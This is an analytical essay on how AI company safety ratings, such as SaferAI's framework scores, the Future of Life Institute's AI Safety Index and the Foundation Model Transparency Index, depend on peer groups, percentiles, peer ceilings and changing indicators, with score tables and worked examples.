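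On SaferAI's scale, a company scores 0 percent on any criterion its framework does not mention, so a rater could reasonably give a company with no framework 0 percent overall. Including such companies would lower the median considerably.

| Companies included | Number | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 12 | 18% |
| Also the six that promised one but had not published it | 18 | 13.5% |
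| Also Alibaba and DeepSeek | 20 | 10.5% |

An estimate of 18 percent for the typical AI developer's score is therefore too high. The peer ceiling of 54 percent would stay the same, because it depends only on the best score for each criterion.

The rule also means that a company that cared only about this ranking might do better to publish nothing than to publish a weak framework. Cohere published a framework and came last with 8 percent, while Mistral published nothing and does not appear. In practice this incentive is probably small, because California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the Future of Life Institute's framework grades also cover companies that have none. Mistral and DeepSeek got an F, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−.

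Only five of the 16 companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, are in both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings. The other four in the AI Safety Index are missing from SaferAI's list because they had no published framework. Meta ranks fourth in both ratings, but the companies below it are largely different.

### Chip makers, cloud companies and frontier developers

The twelve companies SaferAI rates include a chip designer (NVIDIA), two companies with large cloud businesses (Amazon and Microsoft), and specialist developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. MSCI has separate industry groups for semiconductors, software and interactive media. Amazon sells both cloud computing and consumer goods, but MSCI has to assign it to one industry for its letter rating.

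The argument for putting all the companies in one group is that each of them develops AI models and has made the same promise about managing severe risks, so it is fair to ask how good their frameworks are. A company shouldn't get an easier comparison because it also sells chips or groceries.

The argument against putting different kinds of companies in one comparison group is that model development may be a small part of a company's effect on AI risk. A chip maker may affect it mainly through whom it sells to, and a cloud company through which customers' models it hosts. A frontier safety framework may barely cover either. NVIDIA scored 16 percent and Anthropic 34 percent, but this doesn't show which company is further from what its own risks require. If NVIDIA's models are much less capable, a thinner framework might be adequate for them. If its chip sales are the bigger risk, even a perfect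 framework would leave most of the risk unaddressed.

A single comparison group therefore seems reasonable when rating frameworks, but not when rating AI governance as a whole. To rate overall governance, a rater could group companies by activity and rate Amazon twice, once among model developers and once among cloud providers. That would take more work, and some groups would have very few companies.

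Another option is to adjust each company's score for its level of risk before comparing it with others. MSCI did this for environmental and social risks in its 2024 method. It scored a company's exposure to each risk from 0 to 10, scored its management of that risk from 0 to 10, and combined them:

issue score = 7 − (exposure − management)

MSCI treats any exposure below 2 as 2 and keeps the final score between 0 and 10. If a rater applied the formula to AI, a frontier developer with an exposure of 9 and a management score of 6 would get 4. A chip maker with an exposure of 4 and a management score of 4 would get 7, despite its weaker management, because it has less risk to manage. Companies with very different risks could then share a group. The difficult part is scoring exposure, because the rater has to decide how risky each company's AI activities are.

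### How much the choice of group matters

AI governance ratings are too new to show how much the choice of comparison group matters, but ESG ratings give some idea. In *Peer Groups Matter*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) studied four large raters: MSCI, Refinitiv (now part of LSEG), S&P Global and Sustainalytics. Most ESG raters score companies relative to their industry, but they define industries differently.

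Raters can put the same company in different industries. Refinitiv put British American Tobacco in food and beverages, while MSCI and S&P put it in tobacco. In 2014, S&P's tobacco group had nine companies and MSCI's had 36. With the percentile formula from the previous section, moving up one place adds about 11 points in a group of nine and about 3 in a group of 36.

To estimate how much peer groups contribute to disagreement between raters, the researchers used only companies and measures for which both Refinitiv and S&P Global supplied the raw values. This removed disagreements about which topics to cover and how to weight them. They then simulated the scores and divided the remaining disagreement among the raters' scoring methods, the raw measurements, and the choice of industries and peers. When the raw measurements were nearly the same, the choice of industries and peers accounted for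 about 30 percent of the disagreement between industry-level scores, almost eight times as much as measurement did. When the measurements differed substantially, for example because one rater used total carbon emissions and the other used emissions relative to revenue, the choice of industries and peers had about half as much effect as measurement.

They also used the 2014, 2016 and 2018 revisions to GICS, which moved some companies into new groups, as a real-world test. Raters disagreed more about the affected industries, but disagreement about individual companies hardly changed. This suggests that redrawing groups mainly shifts whole industries up or down and has less effect on the differences between companies within them.

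The simulation covers only two raters and a limited set of measures, and it does not separate the effect of putting a company in a different industry from the effect of choosing different companies for the same industry. ESG raters cover thousands of companies, while frontier AI ratings cover about a dozen. The choice of group probably matters more in the AI ratings, because each company has a larger effect on the average and the range.

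### Percentiles in groups of five to twelve

A percentile is misleadingly precise in a small group. The best of five companies is at the 90th percentile, the best of nine at the 94th and the best of twelve at the 96th. Moving up one place adds 20 points in the first group, 11 in the second and 8 in the third. In the AI Safety Index, Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 are nearly the same, but Z.ai would be at the 50th percentile and Alibaba Cloud at the 39th.

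Small differences in judgement can also change how companies rank. SaferAI rates Meta at 21 percent and Google DeepMind at 20. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between a 25 and a 50 on a criterion is not always sharp. If all 65 criteria had the same weight, raising one of them from 25 to 50 would add about 0.4 points to the total. Different judgements on about three criteria could therefore reverse the two companies' order.

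When MSCI checks whether a chief executive's pay is extreme, its rule depends on the size of the comparison group. With 11 or more companies, it flags those in the top tenth. With 5 to 10, it flags only the highest payer, and with fewer than 5 it flags nobody. Under this rule, SaferAI's group of twelve would be just large enough to have a top tenth, which would contain one company, while the Future of Life Institute's group of nine would be too small. MSCI is stricter for governance percentiles, where a country normally needs at least 30 companies to form its own group, and smaller markets such as Ireland and Portugal have to share one.

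Ranking a small group can reasonably be defended if the nine companies are nearly all of those at the frontier, because they are then not a sample from a larger population and Meta really is fourth of nine. But readers can see how small the group is from "fourth of nine" and not from "61st percentile".

### Who picks the group

A company that could pick its own peers would have a reason to pick ones that make it look good. Executive pay is the classic case. Boards often justify a chief executive's salary by comparing it with pay at similar companies, and they can choose which companies count as similar. Including a few larger or more generous companies can make a high salary look ordinary. A board may also have good reasons to include them, such as competing with them for executives, and an outsider who sees only the list will struggle to tell why they were chosen.

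MSCI builds its pay comparison groups from fixed rules on industry, market value and region instead of relying on the board's choice. The AI governance raters also choose the group themselves, so a company cannot simply replace a strong rival with a weak one.

Companies can still stay out of SaferAI's ranking by not publishing a framework, and they can choose which rating to quote. Google DeepMind, for example, ranks third in the AI Safety Index and fifth in SaferAI's rating, so it would presumably prefer to quote the Index.

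Raters also have their own interests and relationships. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi that came third with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. Without G42, the median would still be 18 percent, but Meta would rank third instead of fourth.

The risk is probably greater when rated companies are also customers. AIQA Global hopes to rate both its clients and, through "shadow" ratings, listed companies that never hired it. The companies it rates from the outside may well score lower because it sees less of what they do. If they joined the clients' reference group, the clients' relative scores would rise, as E's did when F joined. AIQA Global could prevent this by calculating the average only from companies it has assessed in the same way.

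## Ratings that use a fixed standard and are still read as rankings

The choice of comparison group should matter much less when a rater scores each company against a written standard, as the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings do. Their scores depend mainly on each company's own practices or promises. But comparison between companies still affects the Index's grades, and both raters list companies in order of score, so people may read the results as a ranking.

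### How the Future of Life Institute's panel grades companies

On June 3, 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave its seven reviewers a grading sheet for each of the six domains. Each sheet presents the evidence company by company and ends with a row of nine boxes, one for each company. Reviewers give each company one letter grade for the whole domain and do not score individual indicators.

The institute then converts the letters to points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them within each domain and then across the six domains. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators, like Existential Safety, or ten, like Information Sharing.

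The institute seems to round down when it turns the total back into a letter. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 points for a C+, so its grade is a C on the scorecard, although it is given as a C+ in the results text of the same report. Anthropic's 2.66 is also just short of a B−.

The standard describes each grade in one line. In Risk Assessment, an A means "Comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations; strong validity, reproducibility, and independent review", with no potential for serious harm. A C means partial assessments with little external input, and an F means no credible assessment. These descriptions do not mention other companies, so the scale is absolute in form.

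The phrase "state-of-the-art" makes the standard for an A slightly relative, though, because it usually means the best that anyone in a field can currently do. If every developer's tests for dangerous capabilities were poor, the least poor could still be state of the art. The other conditions for an A, such as independent review, limit this problem. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers also promise model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art".

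A bigger gap is that reviewers have to interpret words like "robust" and "partial", so the line between a B and a C depends on what each reviewer thinks a robust assessment looks like. The sheets also list relevant provisions of the EU code and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois, but the institute offers these as context and does not tie any grade to them.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

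Stelling and colleagues leave less to the reader's judgment by giving each of their 65 criteria a checklist. One criterion is whether a framework defines the company's risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. A company could meet it by naming an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for biological weapons.

The possible scores on a criterion are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent. The steps are finer at the ends because the researchers think it is especially important to distinguish a complete absence from a token mention. A score of 10 means the company barely acknowledges the point, 50 means it addresses it moderately but with important gaps, and 100 means it meets the highest possible standard. A company scores lower for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will", because outsiders cannot hold it to a tentative statement.

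The paper groups its criteria into four dimensions. One researcher scored three of them and a second scored the fourth. Two more then checked every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies. The criteria are weighted by how important the researchers considered them, but the four dimensions count equally.

| Company | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Overall |
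|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
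| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

No company reaches 50 percent in any dimension. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural, since AI risk management is young and the criteria come from industries with decades of practice.

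### The peer ceiling

SaferAI's scores are absolute, but the last row of the table is a relative benchmark called the peer ceiling. Stelling and colleagues calculate it by taking the highest score that any of the twelve companies got on each of the 65 criteria and combining those scores with the usual weights.

Three of the governance criteria show how this works. Suppose that they were the whole rubric and had equal weights.

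| Criterion | Anthropic | Microsoft | G42 | Best of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Management risk committee | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Average | 33% | 25% | 47% | 72% |

The ceiling would be 72 percent, far above G42's 47, because the companies have different strengths. In the full rubric, the ceilings for the four dimensions are 47, 39, 54 and 75 percent, which average 54.

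Readers can describe the same score in several ways, depending on the benchmark. Anthropic ranks first and gets 63 percent of the peer ceiling, but only about a third of full marks.

| Benchmark | Anthropic | Meta | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks | 34% | 21% | 8% |
| Peer ceiling | 63% | 39% | 15% |
| Median company | 1.9 times | 1.2 times | 0.4 times |
| Rank | 1st of 12 | 4th of 12 | 12th of 12 |

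Measuring companies against the ceiling flatters them most where the whole industry is weak. OpenAI scores 28 percent for risk analysis, which is 72 percent of the ceiling for that dimension. Anthropic scores 49 percent for governance, but that is only 65 percent of the ceiling because other companies have shown how to do better on governance. By share of the ceiling, OpenAI's risk analysis looks better than Anthropic's governance, although it meets much less of the standard.

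The ceiling is most useful as evidence of what companies could do now. Stelling and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gap by comparing dimensions. In governance, the ceiling is 75 percent and the median is 20 percent, which suggests that good practices exist but most companies have not adopted them. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39 percent, so the industry may still have to develop better methods.

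The 54 percent figure may be too optimistic for a few reasons. The researchers warn that a practice that suits one company may not suit another, and that a published promise may never become a practice. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five they count as frontier developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Frontier developers could learn from those companies, but a company with less capable models may find it easier to promise a lot.

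With twelve companies and 65 criteria, picking the maximum probably also pushes the ceiling up a little. If the researchers scored one company too generously on a criterion, that score may become the ceiling, but if they scored it too harshly, another company's score usually takes its place.

### How comparison gets into the grades

A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute sees all nine companies at once. On the Safety Frameworks sheet, Anthropic's column has a detailed summary of its policies, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are listed as having no public framework.

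Educational researchers have found a similar problem in essay marking. An average essay tends to get a higher mark after several poor ones than after several good ones, which they call a contrast effect. If this happens on the panel, a middling framework would get a better grade next to four missing ones than alone. Nobody outside the institute can check, because it keeps individual grades confidential. The effect could be weaker here, since reviewers can look back and forth between companies before settling on a grade.

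The published grades are more direct evidence that reviewers try to separate companies. On the written scale for Safety Frameworks, an F means "No credible framework". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework but still got a D−, partly because reviewers credited them for their dedicated safety teams.

In Existential Safety, a D on the written scale means a weak strategy and an F means no credible one. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy", yet gave them a D+, a D+ and a D, and gave the other six an F. According to the institute, the three scored higher only because of their research record and support for outside researchers. That credit is defensible because those are two of the domain's four indicators, but the grades no longer quite match the written definitions and partly record that three companies do more than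 the other six.

The choice of indicators can introduce comparison before anyone assigns a grade. The institute says it focused its indicators on areas where it could identify "meaningful differences between companies". For example, it leaves out spending on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) because companies rarely disclose it. This makes sense for a rating that relies on public evidence, but it also means a failing shared by the whole industry may not count against anyone. The Index does not apply this approach strictly, since it includes an indicator on controlled trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, which no company had run on the models assessed.

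SaferAI takes its criteria from outside the AI industry, so it keeps some that don't distinguish between companies. For example, all twelve companies score 0 percent on promising that outside evaluators can write their reports independently and without suppression. Removing that criterion would not change the ranking, but it is one of the more informative criteria for judging how far the industry is from good practice.

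The institute also compares the companies in its summary of the results. It praises Anthropic for a "comparatively detailed" framework and Z.ai for being more transparent than its Chinese peers. It also ranks the companies, placing Mistral "dead last". Fortune (2025) did the same when it reported on the previous edition, giving Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the "top three spots" and listing the other five "in order".

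Small changes in grading could have altered that order. In the Future of Life Institute's scores for that edition, the last five companies were within 0.19 points of each other, and Z.ai was only 0.02 ahead of Meta. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company from a D to a D+, its overall score rises by 0.3 ÷ 5 ÷ 6 = 0.01. Two such changes in Meta's grades would have tied it with Z.ai.

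Headlines are a partial exception. The Future of Life Institute lists about twenty from coverage of the Summer 2026 edition, and only a couple name the top company. Several others are about the whole industry, such as "Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns". One, "The Latest AI Safety Rankings Are In. Nobody Gets an A", covers both the ranking and the grades. The institute chose which headlines to list, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that journalists notice an absolute level when the best grade is low enough to be news.

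### Whether a panel needs comparison to calibrate

One objection is that experts cannot grade consistently without comparing companies. Someone who grades Anthropic on Monday and Mistral on Friday, with only the word "robust" as a guide, may interpret the word differently by Friday. Seeing the companies together makes it easier to treat the same evidence in the same way.

Comparing evidence across companies helps reviewers apply the same standard to everyone, and it does not make the scores relative. Companies that make equivalent promises should get equal scores. SaferAI's reviewers check scores across companies, and when a company updated its framework during the study, they also looked again at the others' scores.

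It is a weaker argument for letting the best company in the group define what counts as good. All nine companies in the Index are AI developers, and a reviewer who calibrates only on them has no example of an A. The institute could ask a few reviewers to grade one company alone, to test whether it gets the same grade when the reviewer has never seen the others. It could also give the panel worked examples from outside the industry, such as an anonymised description of how a nuclear operator assesses risk.

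More detailed rubrics would also help. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). A reviewer with 21 specific indicators has less need to rely on a general impression of the field, although "gold standard" could still mean either the best existing framework or the best possible one.

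The distortion in the AI Safety Index is probably modest. A panel that graded purely on a curve would have given some company an A, but this panel gave no domain grade above a B+. Contrast effects could plausibly shift a score by a fraction of a grade, which is too little to make a C+ developer look excellent but enough to move a company across a grade boundary.

Comparing companies in one sitting also helps readers who want a ranking, because the order is less sensitive than the scores to how strict the panel is. If one reviewer is a step harsher than the rest on all nine companies, every score in that domain falls but the order stays the same. Scores in different domains are harder to compare, because not every reviewer grades every domain. Existential Safety has the lowest grades, and part of the reason could be that its reviewers were stricter, although their written comments suggest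 that there was much to criticize.

### How the order depends on the rubric

A different rubric can easily change a ranking, even though a harsh reviewer may leave its order unchanged. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21 percent) just above Google DeepMind (20 percent). They note that AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's broader scorecard of companies' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The AI Safety Index also puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

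The raters disagree mostly because they measure different things. SaferAI looks only at frameworks, and Meta's has more explicit commitments on modelling how risks could lead to harm and on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording, such as that a safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two raters also count things like published safety research. A list that the Future of Life Institute uses has 40 relevant papers from Google DeepMind since 2023 and nine from Meta. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent with both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, but the match is a coincidence because the two scores are shares of different standards.

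Even within SaferAI's rubric, the order depends on the weights. Google DeepMind beats Meta on risk treatment but trails it by varying margins on the other three dimensions. If risk treatment counted double, the rounded scores in the table above would put Google DeepMind ahead, at about 22 percent to 21. At the top, Anthropic leads on treatment and governance, and OpenAI leads on identification and analysis. If identification and analysis counted double, OpenAI would come first, with about 32 percent to Anthropic's 31. Stelling and colleagues weight the dimensions evenly, which is a reasonable default, but someone who thinks companies must understand a risk before they can govern it could reasonably give identification and analysis more weight.

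The Safety Frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index is a closer comparison, because the institute took the domain's indicators and some of the evidence from SaferAI but had its own panel do the grading. Five companies appear in both ratings.

| Company | SaferAI score | AI Safety Index grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
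| xAI | 16% | D |

The two ratings rank the companies in nearly the same order, with only Meta and Google DeepMind swapped, but the levels they assign differ much more. On the institute's scale, a B describes a robust framework with minor gaps, and Anthropic's B− is only one step below that. SaferAI's 34 percent falls, on average, between "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed".

Timing could explain some of the difference, since the panel graded newer versions of several frameworks. But it is unlikely to explain Anthropic's result, because SaferAI scored version 2.2 of the company's policy and the panel graded version 3.2, by which time Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. A more likely explanation is that the institute's scale is easier, either as written or as reviewers apply it when they can see four companies with no framework. It is impossible to tell which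 from the grades alone.

So two raters can each score companies against a fixed standard, use largely the same indicators and agree on the order, yet give readers very different ideas of how good the best company is. This gives readers some reason to trust the order more than the scores themselves, and may be part of why people treat these ratings as rankings.

However, the ratings share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The institute takes its framework indicators from SaferAI and bases its list of safety research on Stein-Perlman's. When the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch both put Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta, their scores partly reflect the same papers.

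## How an industry baseline moves

A company's score can rise between two editions of a rating because the company improved, as most readers will assume, but also because its peers changed or because companies joined or left the reference group. The score can also rise because the rater changed the scale, for example by adding indicators, replacing reviewers or gathering evidence in a new way.

These four causes affect absolute and relative scores differently. The table also includes the requirement (the level of practice adequate for the risk), which can change without affecting any score.

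| What changes | Effect on an absolute score | Effect on a relative score |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own practices | Moves it | Moves it, unless peers change equally |
| Peers' practices | None | Moves it |
| Membership of the group | None | Usually moves it |
| The rater's scale | Moves it | Moves it if the new scale suits some companies better than others |
| The requirement | None, unless the rater raises the standard | None |

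An absolute rating can still mislead readers about the industry. A company's score does not depend on who else is in the group, but journalists often report the industry average, which can change when companies join or leave.

### When the requirement rises and scores stand still

Suppose a company scores 45 points and needs 50 to manage its current models safely. If its next models are more dangerous and it needs 70, its shortfall grows from 5 points to 25, but its score and rank stay the same.

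This probably happened in the first half of 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos wrote working exploits for the software flaws it found, without human guidance and sometimes for less than $50 a run. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, within days of its public release. Security and testing that were good enough for earlier models are unlikely to be good enough for these. Yet Anthropic's overall score in the AI Safety Index barely changed, from 2.67 in December 2025 to 2.66 in July 2026.

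Meanwhile, the four highest-scoring companies all weakened their promises to pause, which the index's reviewers called "moving the goalposts", Axios reported. A rater who checked only whether companies kept their promises could have missed the change, because a weaker promise is easier to keep.

Governments can also raise the minimum that companies must meet. In its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute wrote that new rules such as California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice were "raising the baseline" for responsible behaviour. It meant what companies ought to do rather than what they typically do, which may not have changed at all. A legal minimum may also be too low for the risk.

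A rater can build the requirement into a score, as MSCI did in its 2024 method, which scored a company's management of a risk relative to its exposure to that risk. If a company's management score stays at 5 while its exposure score rises from 5 to 8, its overall score on that issue falls from 7 to 4. A similar formula for AI would lower a developer's score whenever its models became more dangerous and its safeguards did not improve.

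### Catch-up and movement of the leader

Economists have a similar problem when they study why a country became more productive. It may have moved closer to the best methods in use elsewhere, or the best methods may themselves have improved. The Malmquist index separates the two, and Färe, Grosskopf and colleagues applied it to industrialised countries in 1994. The full method compares many inputs and outputs, but a simple version works for a single score:

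growth in a company's score = catch-up × movement of the leader

Movement of the leader is the best score in the new edition divided by the best score in the old one. Catch-up is the company's new share of the leader's score divided by its old share.

In the earlier example of five companies that all gained 15 points, company D went from 30 to 45 and the leader went from 60 to 75. D's score grew by a factor of 1.5, which is the product of the leader's growth (a factor of 1.25) and the growth in D's share of the leader's score (from 50 to 60 percent, a factor of 1.2). A reader who looked only at that share would see a rise of a fifth, although D's score rose by half.

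The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored companies on the same 100 indicators in October 2023 and May 2024, and the top score rose from 54 to 85.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | Growth | Catch-up | Movement of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.57 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 1.02 | 0.65 | 1.57 |

OpenAI disclosed slightly more than before, but its score went from 89 percent to 58 percent of the leader's. A catch-up factor below 1 means a company is falling behind, even if its own score rose.

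The method requires the same scale in both years, because a change of scale could account for the leader's apparent progress. It also requires a score of zero to mean a complete absence of what is being measured. The AI Safety Index gives an F zero points, but a company with an F may still do something about safety, so a company that moves from 0.4 to 0.8 has not necessarily become twice as safe. If a newcomer becomes the leader, the change in the top score partly reflects a change in which companies are rated.

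### The Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. Causes other than changes in developers' openness account for much of the fall and make the rise harder to interpret. The averages alone therefore don't show that developers became far more open in about half a year and then lost most of the gain.

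| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Developers | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Joined / left since the previous edition | – | 6 / 2 | 4 / 5 |
| Indicators unchanged since the previous edition | – | 100 | 9 |
| Who compiled the evidence | Researchers | Developers | Seven developers; researchers for the other six |

The rise in 2024 is easier to interpret because *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept both the indicators and the threshold for awarding each point. The average score rose 21 points, and the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average. The other two points came almost entirely from the departure of Cohere and Inflection, which had scored below the rest on average. The six newcomers barely affected the average because they scored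 57.5 on average, about a point less than the other eight.

However, the researchers changed how they gathered evidence. In 2023 they searched the internet for what each developer had published. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, which could include information that was not yet public. Developers released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without that information, the average would have been about 44.

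The new disclosures were a gain because the reports are public. For example, AI21 Labs revealed the carbon emissions from building its model. But the rise in scores is weaker evidence that developers had become more open in general, since many released information only when researchers asked for it and were about to publish a score.

Some developers also gained points because they had less to disclose. Scores on data labour, which covers the people who create or label training data, rose from 17 to 50 percent. Three developers reported using no outside workers, and the other eleven averaged only 36 percent.

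In 2025 Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators, adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the Stanford centre that runs the index, the team made several indicators stricter so that companies would get credit only for useful information. In earlier editions, for example, a developer could earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities. It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. Some questions became easier, such as the one on data sources, where developers now have to name only their top five of each type instead of all of them.

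The membership changed as well, and its effect on the average can be worked out from the published scores.

| Change from May 2024 to December 2025 | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| Five developers left | −2.6 |
| The nine remaining developers' scores changed | −6.1 |
| Four developers joined | −8.5 |
| Total | −17.2 |

Almost two-thirds of the fall therefore came from changes in membership. The four newcomers were Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, and none of them scored above 32.

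The average fall was only 1.9 points, rather than 6.1, among the seven companies whose evidence the researchers gathered in the same way both times. These companies wrote their own reports in both years. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to compile their 2025 evidence from public sources. Mistral fell by 37 points and Anthropic by 5.

Leaving out Mistral and Anthropic may hide some real decline, because not writing a report can be a sign that a company is less open. Only 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit one in 2025, down from 74 percent. Wan and colleagues also looked at six indicators on which a company scores only if it has released something that anyone could find, such as its model weights. Developers that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six, compared with 3.5 for the others. This suggests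 that the companies that did not write reports really are less open, although they probably also lose points because the researchers cannot find everything.

Engaging with the researchers matters a lot even after the first round of scoring. In 2025 the team sent every company its initial scores and invited a response. The final scores were 9.7 points higher on average, a bigger change than the 6.1-point fall among the nine developers.

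The seven companies' scores also changed in very different ways, which the average does not show. From 2024 to 2025, IBM rose from 64 to 95 while Meta fell from 60 to 31. Both wrote their own reports in both years and faced the same new questions, so a general tightening of the scale cannot explain why they moved in opposite directions. Some of the new rules may have suited IBM better. For example, a developer can now earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the company that has it, which helps developers whose business customers run the models themselves. But such rules are unlikely to account for most of the 64-point gap between the two companies in 2025.

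The clearest evidence of decline is that some companies stopped publishing particular facts. Between 2024 and 2025, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta disclosed that it trained Llama 2 on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use without the number of chips. These examples do not depend on how strict the scale was in either year.

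*Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports the industry's fall from 58 to 41 with a reminder that the criteria are new. Its title is accurate for Meta and OpenAI, and probably for Mistral, but not for IBM or Writer, which gained 16 points. For the industry as a whole, the 17-point fall greatly overstates the decline that the evidence can support.

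*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) proposed using the index to judge whether developers were becoming more or less transparent, and also announced that later versions would adjust the indicators as the field changed. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict, because changing the indicators makes scores harder to compare between years. Bommasani and colleagues compare their index to the Human Development Index, whose designers revised it several times in the 1990s and 2000s. Those revisions also made scores harder to compare, but the Human Development Index is still one of the most trusted measures of its kind.

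The latest edition is from December 2025. Wan and colleagues expect training data scores to improve in the next one, because the EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and the researchers aligned their indicators with the EU's template. The industry average could then rise because of the law, even if no company became more willing to share information.

### The AI Safety Index, 2024 to 2026

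The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of the AI Safety Index and tries to keep the indicators stable so that readers can follow companies over time. The first edition, in December 2024, gave Anthropic a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
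| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) |
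| Average of all companies | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| Average of the same seven companies | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |
| Indicators | 34 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Between July 2025 and July 2026, the average score of all companies fell from 1.40 to 1.27, while the average for the seven companies in all three editions rose from 1.40 to 1.47. The overall average fell because Alibaba Cloud and Mistral joined with low scores.

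OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03, from just above the 2.3 boundary to just below it. A one-step change by one reviewer moves the score by about 0.01, so three such changes could account for the drop. Two reviewers left the panel between those editions and one joined, so the grade could have changed without any returning reviewer changing their mind.

OpenAI's total stayed nearly constant, but its domain grades changed more. They fell in Risk Assessment (B to C+), Governance and Accountability (C+ to C) and Information Sharing (B to B−), and rose in Current Harms (C− to C) and Existential Safety (D to D+). A reader interested in OpenAI's testing of dangerous capabilities would learn more from the drop in Risk Assessment than from the overall grade.

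Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in July 2026 because xAI and Z.ai, which had been ahead of it, both fell below 0.9. Meta's own score improved from 1.10 to 1.32, but it would have come fourth even with its old score.

Meta did not answer the institute's questionnaire for the December 2025 edition but answered the one for the next edition, while xAI did the reverse. This may have affected their scores, because answering is itself one of the indicators and the answers give reviewers evidence they could not get elsewhere. Some of xAI's fall could therefore reflect missing evidence rather than worse practices, although reviewers also found no sign of a meaningful safety team.

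DeepSeek's score is the hardest to explain. It rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year, and it seems unlikely that the company's practices changed that much in both directions. In December 2025 the institute began giving reviewers a summary of China's AI regulations, so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by Western habits of voluntary disclosure. This may explain why DeepSeek and Z.ai both rose in that edition, but not why they fell in July 2026, when reviewers still had the summary. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the six people who served on both panels became stricter.

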